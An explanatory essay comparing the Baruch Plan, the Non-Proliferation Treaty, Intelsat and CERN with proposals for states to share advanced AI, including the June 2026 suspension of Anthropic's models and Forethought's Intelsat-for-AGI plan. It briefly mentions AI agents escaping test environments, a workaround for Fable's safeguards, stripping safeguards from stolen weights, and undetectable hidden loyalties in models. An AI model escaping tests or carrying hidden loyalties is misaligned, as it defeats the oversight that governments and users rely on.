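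Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have frightened the Soviets, and many American officials did not want to give up the bomb. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection that old proves little by itself, but it is consistent with both governments continuing their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

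Public opinion helped get the plan proposed and then made it harder to change. Scientists campaigned for international control, and Truman committed himself to the principle partly because of pressure at home. But in September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 weakened support for cooperation. The American press mostly liked Baruch's speech, but Time's *International* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Baruch had told the public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to bargain it away.

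### Reactors in return for inspection

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in a speech to the UN. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested atomic bombs, and keeping the technology secret looked pointless. Under the plan, nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower hoped this would also shrink the stockpiles available for bombs.

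The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States and other suppliers mostly supplied their customers directly, and the agency's main job became checking what those customers did. Its Board of Governors, now 35 countries, decides by vote, and no member has a veto. But if the board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

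The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this trade into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology, and suppliers promise to help. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

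Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a large plant, that much can go missing within the normal measurement error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

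India's case showed how risky it was for a supplier to rely on a promise. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist yet, and the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect regularly. Indian scientists built a separate plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, using chemical methods the Americans had made public.

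On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word. The peaceful label was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. Raja Ramanna, who led the work, admitted in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

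Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on limits to their sales. Pakistan, which had begun its own bomb project in 1972, now had a stronger reason to finish it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975 and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

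Joining the treaty did not stop every country from cheating either. Iraq was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it inside a complex they had been visiting for years. The 1946 consultants had predicted this difficulty. Since 1997, the IAEA has offered members an additional agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, but countries can decline it.

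It is hard to say whether the bargain did more good than harm. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany explain part of the difference. In "Spreading Temptation" (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. But Nicholas Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because they attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions.

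Both may be right, because they studied different things. A country whose power station runs on imported fuel depends on its suppliers, but a country that has learned to separate plutonium can keep doing so after the suppliers leave.

Ordinary voters had little influence on the terms. Eisenhower's speech grew out of a plan to tell Americans frankly about the danger of nuclear war, and he added the proposal for peaceful uses of atomic energy because the early drafts offered no hope. Travelling exhibitions then promoted the idea abroad. The treaty owed more to open argument among governments. Ireland campaigned for it at the UN from 1958, and countries without the bomb insisted on the promises about civilian technology and disarmament, though they had no way to enforce the promise to disarm.

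### Satellites, with votes for those who used them

In 1962, when the United States was far ahead in communications satellites, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a worldwide system with foreign partners. Several senators objected that taxpayers had paid for the technology and a private monopoly would profit from it. They talked for so long that the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927. The public argument was about who should own the American share, while diplomats and telephone administrations settled the international terms.

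On 20 August 1964, eleven countries founded the consortium that became Intelsat, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid for them, under the agreement published by Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1966). Votes were divided in the same proportions. Comsat started with 61%, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%.

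Comsat could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. It needed votes worth another 12.5 points, which was more than Australia, Canada and Japan had together, so at least one European member had to agree. The founders also reserved up to 17% for later members, which would shrink everyone's share and could reduce Comsat's from 61% to a minimum of 50.6%.

Other countries accepted this lopsided arrangement partly because only the United States could launch such a satellite at the time, and a small country could rent a few circuits without paying for a rocket. The Americans also needed partners, because a satellite call to Brazil requires a ground station there. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* calls satellites "facilities ideally suited for joint use by many States". This was an argument for keeping Intelsat's monopoly, but the physics supports that description.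 Most importantly, the 1964 terms were temporary, and members had agreed to negotiate permanent ones within a few years.

The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the system. A country that accounted for 5% of the traffic paid 5% of the capital and received 5% of the income. If its traffic rose to 8%, it bought the additional three percentage points from members whose share had fallen. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and nearly all the other members, voting together, could outvote the largest ones. Each government also had one vote in a separate assembly. Comsat gradually lost its role as manager, and by the early 1980s its share had fallen to roughly a quarter because other countries' traffic had grown faster.

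Cheating was hardly a problem for Intelsat. It could measure traffic and disconnect a ground station whose owner didn't pay. Members promised to consult the others before launching commercial satellites that might take business from Intelsat, and nobody could hide a satellite used to sell telephone service. The agreement exempted systems built for national security, so no government had to give up a military advantage to join.

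Intelsat had 109 member countries by 1983, and most of them didn't need to build their own satellites because they could share Intelsat's. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. To protect Intelsat's monopoly, the United States agreed to launch France and West Germany's Symphonie satellite only if they didn't use it commercially. This unintentionally gave Intelsat's strongest partners a reason to compete. It helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the commercial launch market.

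### Physics with nothing to hide

After the Second World War, European physicists were leaving for American laboratories, which had machines that no single European country could afford. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that Europeans build a laboratory together. Twelve countries founded CERN, the European nuclear research organisation near Geneva, in 1954. Early discussions had included a joint reactor, but the founders left it out because reactors had military and commercial value.

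CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote on the council. Germany now pays about a fifth of the budget and can be outvoted by countries that pay far less. There is little need for inspections because members can read what CERN has discovered in its published papers.

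CERN has been a great scientific success. Its physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989. It also let West German scientists work beside former enemies within ten years of the Second World War, and it cooperated with Soviet laboratories from the 1960s. But it did not stop Britain and France from building nuclear weapons separately. Its openness also has political limits. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

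CERN had to win a public vote before it could start building. Opponents in Geneva feared that the laboratory would threaten Swiss neutrality and make the city a target, and they forced a referendum in June 1953. Voters backed CERN by 16,539 to 7,332. CERN's ban on military work gave supporters a strong answer to these fears, although scientists and diplomats had drafted it before the vote.

### When did sharing reduce rivalry?

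| | Could a member make a weapon with what it received? | Could the others take it back? | What did a country lose by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Yes, by seizing plants on its soil | Only by force | Little, if it could build its own bomb |
| **Civilian nuclear aid** | Yes, if it could separate plutonium or enrich uranium | New fuel, but not knowledge | Fuel, equipment and training |
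| **Intelsat** | Hardly | Yes, by disconnecting it | Cheap worldwide links |
| **CERN** | Hardly | Access to the machines, but not published results | A say in the research and easier access to the machines |

Sharing was safest when members received a service and the equipment stayed under joint control. Intelsat's members could make calls by satellite without learning how to build rockets. Canada gave India a reactor that produced plutonium, and had no way to recover the plutonium once relations broke down. A government that holds a copy of an AI model's weights would be in a position like India's, while one that can only send questions to the model would be more like a member of Intelsat.

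Sharing also worked better when a country could not easily do as well alone. In 1964 Brazil had no prospect of launching its own satellites, whereas Stalin expected to have his own bomb within a few years. This is a reason to offer a share early, before the other side has its own project to protect. But a country that is far behind today may expect to catch up, and will want a share that can grow. Intelsat's members got larger shares as their traffic grew. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its members into two fixed classes, based on whether they had tested a bomb before 1967, and India refused to sign partly because it considered this unfair.

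None of these arrangements got the United States and the Soviet Union to share the technology at the centre of their rivalry. They did work together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably reduced the number of countries building these weapons, but it did not slow the two superpowers, and the world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

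## What would sharing advanced AI among cooperating states involve?

Proposals for states to share AI range from exchanging accident reports to jointly owning the world's most powerful model. What a member would receive and risk depends on what is shared. An accident report may embarrass the government that shares it, but a government can never take back a model's weights once it has handed them over.

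### What could states share?

Knowledge about safety is the easiest thing to share. If one country discovers how AI agents escape from a common kind of test environment, others can fix theirs before their own agents escape. Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to compare testing methods, and the US and China, though rivals, could use their new channel to share incident reports.

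Sharing safety research carries a small risk of helping a rival, because methods invented for safety can also improve a product. Researchers trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly for safety reasons, and the method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for research that rivals could do together without helping each other too much. They thought verification methods and shared protocols might qualify.

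Income is fairly safe to share as well, since receiving money doesn't show a country how a model works. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of world output. A government can also buy shares in the companies, as Norway's oil fund does, but poor countries can't afford many.

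A member given only access can use a model it could not have built, while the owner keeps the weights. But the owner may be able to read the member's questions, which matters if they come from a defence ministry, and can cut off access. The owner also takes a risk, because customers can train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

Chips give a country more independence. It can keep running any model it has a copy of, even after a dispute with the supplier. The supplier can refuse to sell it more chips, but the country may already have used the first batch to train a rival model, or resold it. More than 30 European countries avoid some of these problems by sharing publicly owned supercomputers through EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

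Sharing a model's weights gives states the most independence but carries the most risk, because a government with a copy can run the model in secret and remove its safeguards. Joint development goes further, since each member's engineers also learn how to build the next model and can take that knowledge home, as A. Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs.

### The June 2026 suspension

Most countries' only share in frontier AI is access to it, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could end that access. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To ensure it complied, the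 company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but a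 hospital in Lyon would have lost the model either way.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day. A group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos the week before, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision to lift the controls followed security commitments by Anthropic. OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

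The episode is strong evidence that a government can cut off access overnight, but it shows little about how much harm that would do. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable, because it had been on sale for only a few days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Losing every American model after ten years of use would be far worse.

Foreign leaders still took the suspension as a warning against relying on one supplier. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Union had launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology earlier that month, before the suspension, which then gave the plan's supporters a good example. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for European "AI sovereignty", according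 to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the Trump administration had damaged its own programme for selling American AI abroad.

The technology site The Decoder reports that European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government. Europe would need a promise from Washington and something to withhold if Washington broke it. It could withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

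### Coalitions that share chips

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI, and keeping outsiders from undercutting these two efforts, largely by controlling chip exports. The name recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which offered a similar bargain.

Amodei made a similar proposal for democracies in June 2026, with more emphasis on defence. Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, speed up the approval of drugs designed with AI, and protect one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards.

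Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei proposes no voting rule, budget or court, so the United States could suspend a partner's access, as it did that same month, and the partner would have nowhere to appeal.

Neither coalition exists. The closest thing to one is Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, which the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other countries signed in December 2025. It is a statement of intent and does not guarantee anyone access to a model.

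### China's organisation

China has gone furthest in creating a formal body. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more soon followed. The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union.

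WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that its Council will decide by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 37 states ratify, 25 could hold a meeting and 17 of them could pass a decision, so China would have no veto. A member can leave with a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras doubts the organisation's future if few other states ratify.

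WAICO members would get training, joint research, common technical standards and help in finding suppliers. Xi Jinping also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, or 50 each if spread evenly over 100 countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO offers dozens of nations a seat, but its functions do not include limiting which AI systems members may train.

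Its plan to encourage open-source AI could matter more than the seminars. A country that downloads a model's weights can keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing does, provided it has the chips. No government could have switched off such a model in June, but no one could recall it either if it turned out to be dangerous. Chinese developers have published the weights of many good models, but Alibaba didn't release those of its November flagship, so relying on open models doesn't necessarily give a country the best AI.

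### One project owned by several states

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing projects would become part of. They gave the idea a single sentence and did not discuss who would belong to the project, who would vote or who would pay.

That October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, but not on narrow AI, and would share the benefits fairly among themselves. The paper sets aside whether such a moratorium is politically feasible, although that is the most important question about the proposal.

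Forethought has published the most detailed plan. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, gives the practical details but warns that many of the specifics are surely wrong.

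The nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. That limit is a thousand times the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence, whereas Forethought wants several governments to control it.

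Ownership would be divided like this:

- The United States would have 52%.
- The other eight founders would have 15% between them.
- Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get 10%, half of it in equal shares and half in proportion to population.
- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would get profits but no votes.

Votes would be allocated by ownership share, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone, and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a major decision that the United States wanted.

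The draft treaty omits the condition about founders, and without it the other rules might not restrain the United States at all. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the votes attached to those shares lapsed. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to make every major decision by itself.

Forethought's proposal would also make it physically difficult for the United States to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

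Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Two points are enough to draw the line. If three countries each hold one point, any two can find the key, but one alone can't, because countless lines pass through its point. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine countries can unlock the weights, but five can't. This protects the weights in storage, but the chips must decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them then.

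Public debate has a part in this plan, which begins with advocates persuading the United States to open talks. Forethought also wants a design ready in case an event suddenly changes the political mood. If that happens, leaders in a hurry will probably choose from plans people have already discussed.

### What could middle powers do together?

Canada, France and Japan are rich, but none of them has an AI developer that matches the leading American ones. Countries like these could together build a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory with many member states. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025 for a plan to build AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 chips. Those would be computing centres for many users rather than one laboratory building one frontier model.

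CERN is a poor guide to a shared AI laboratory because it publishes its results. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give them to everyone, while keeping them secret would require guards, security clearances and rules about who could see what. An AI laboratory would also be much more expensive than CERN. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, whereas CERN's budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year.

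Another precedent is Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970 because no European company could compete with Boeing on its own. Airbus took 33 years to catch up, first delivering more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. An AI consortium that took half as long might still be too late to compete.

It might still be worth starting one to bargain with. Forethought suggests that democracies outside the United States form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project. Forethought concedes that many such demands look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe superintelligence is close. It also lists threatening to sell the machines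 to China, which would make the race worse if Washington refused to give in and the coalition went ahead with the sale.

| Design | What members would share | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's 2023 idea** | Development | Not specified | A sentence in a blog post |
| **MAGIC** | Development and benefits | Member states | A paper |
| **Chips for Peace** | Chips, benefits and safety rules | Each government | An article |
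| **Coalition of democracies** | Chips, defence and safety rules | Each government | An essay |
| **Intelsat for AGI** | Development, profits and access | Members, with 52% of votes for the US | A research note with a draft treaty |
| **CERN for AI** | Compute and research | Mostly European governments | Shared supercomputers exist, but no joint frontier laboratory |
| **Middle-power consortium** | Money, chips and development | Not settled | A proposal |
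| **WAICO** | Training, standards and open-source work | A council of members | An agreement with 37 signatories |

### When does it pay to join?

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of winning a race for a prize worth 100, so racing is worth 10 to it on average. A group that is certain to win offers the state 15% of the prize if it joins. The state might doubt the offer, so let *q* be the chance that the group keeps its promise. Joining is then worth 15*q* on average, which is more than racing is worth if *q* is above two-thirds.

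A finance minister who put the chance of Washington keeping such a promise at 80% in May, and at 60% after the June suspension, should switch from joining to racing. But a state with only a 1% chance of winning the race should join if *q*, the chance that Washington keeps its promise, is above one in fifteen. Weak states therefore have reason to join even when the promise is quite doubtful, whereas strong states need much more confidence in it.

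The example leaves out what makes the generous offer possible. If the racers' chances of winning add up to 100% and racing does no damage, their expected winnings already add up to the whole prize, so the group can't give every member more than that member would expect from racing. Cooperation has to create extra value, most obviously by making disaster less likely.

Suppose a race carries a 30% risk of ruining the prize for everybody, and the joint project is safe. Racing is then worth 7 to the small state, which should join if *q* is above 47%. A leader with a 60% chance of winning the race expects 42 from racing, so a 52% share looks attractive. If the leader thinks racing is harmless, it expects 60 and turns the offer down. American membership of something like Forethought's project may therefore depend on whether the president believes that racing is dangerous.

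The example also assumes that a broken promise leaves a state no worse off than if it had raced and lost. A state that had closed its own AI programme might be worse off, and if the difference is 5, *q* must be above 75%. The group might also fail to win, and a state that raced would have to pay for chips and electricity. Perhaps most importantly, part of the prize is military power, which states can't divide like money. A 15% share of the profits does little for a country that fears invasion if the state that might invade it controls that power.

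### Theft

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its model weights, and judged that no developer could yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states.

With more member states, the model's weights could leak from more buildings, staff and governments. If each of nine countries had a 3% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be 24%. But several companies already hold weights of similar value. If five companies each had a 10% chance a year of losing theirs, the chance of at least one loss would be 41%. Whether a joint project would be safer depends on whether governments would guard its weights much better than companies guard theirs now.

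Forethought also hopes that outsiders with a share of the benefits will have less reason to steal model weights. That is plausible for a country that wants better hospitals, but an army that wants to use a model without safeguards or outside monitoring would still have a reason to steal them.

### Too much power in one place

The main attraction of a project with a monopoly on frontier AI is that it could slow down without losing to a rival. But it would also have no rival to expose its mistakes, and anyone who seized control of it would have unmatched power. This is one reason Forethought isn't sure that a joint project is better than well-regulated private companies.

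The argument for sharing is that several governments would watch one another, which would be safer than a project run by the United States alone. The comparison is fair, but the other governments would have little control over daily operations because the United States would win every ordinary vote. The public would have no direct vote, and neither would the scientific bodies that many Americans would put in charge.

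In "AI and Catastrophic Risk" (2023), Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly supported laboratories in several countries that would cooperate on safety. If one failed or fell into the wrong hands, the others could defend against it. This spreads power more widely but creates more places from which model weights could leak.

### What would excluded states do?

Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. A Chinese official who believed him would have a strong reason to race, or to steal model weights, if a coalition of democracies denied China chips. Amodei expects the coalition to attract outsiders by making membership valuable. But a government has to reject AI-powered repression to join, and China's would probably see that rule as aimed at itself. Building a coalition to outcompete China would also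 make it hard to persuade Beijing to join the pacing that Amodei proposed in September.

Forethought's plan could speed up the race too, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those that would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts this in return for a lead big enough to let the project stop and start development. To discourage racing, the plan offers benefits to countries that give up frontier training: cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. China could buy a larger stake as a later member, and Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make Chinese membership more likely.

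The free share is small. If 190 countries qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the profits. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that is about $9 billion, or roughly $6 per Chinese person. A country that thinks it has even a 10% chance of winning the race would want far more. China is at most about a year behind, by Amodei's own estimate. The offer makes more sense for countries with no chance of winning, but most of them aren't racing.

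### Promises after success

The United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and foreign investment to build superintelligence. Once it has superintelligence, it might no longer need its partners and could refuse to share the system or its benefits. Access keys split among members, data centres abroad and shutdown switches are meant to prevent this. These safeguards would work only if the other members noticed a breach in time, and if the host country hadn't already copied the weights or disconnected the switches.

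Forethought would also forbid the project from building an AI that is loyal to any one country or person. Other members would have to check that the project follows this rule, but researchers can't yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model.

Members could instead insist on being paid along the way. If a state was due to receive its 15 in ten equal yearly instalments and the payments stopped after seven years, it would still have 10.5, more than it expected from racing. This works for income from models that companies can already sell, but not for benefits that only superintelligence could produce.

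Forethought's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members benefited from a similar delay because the United States still needed them once the system was running. The partners of a country that controlled superintelligence might have nothing to bargain with, so they would need to settle the permanent terms before superintelligence was built.
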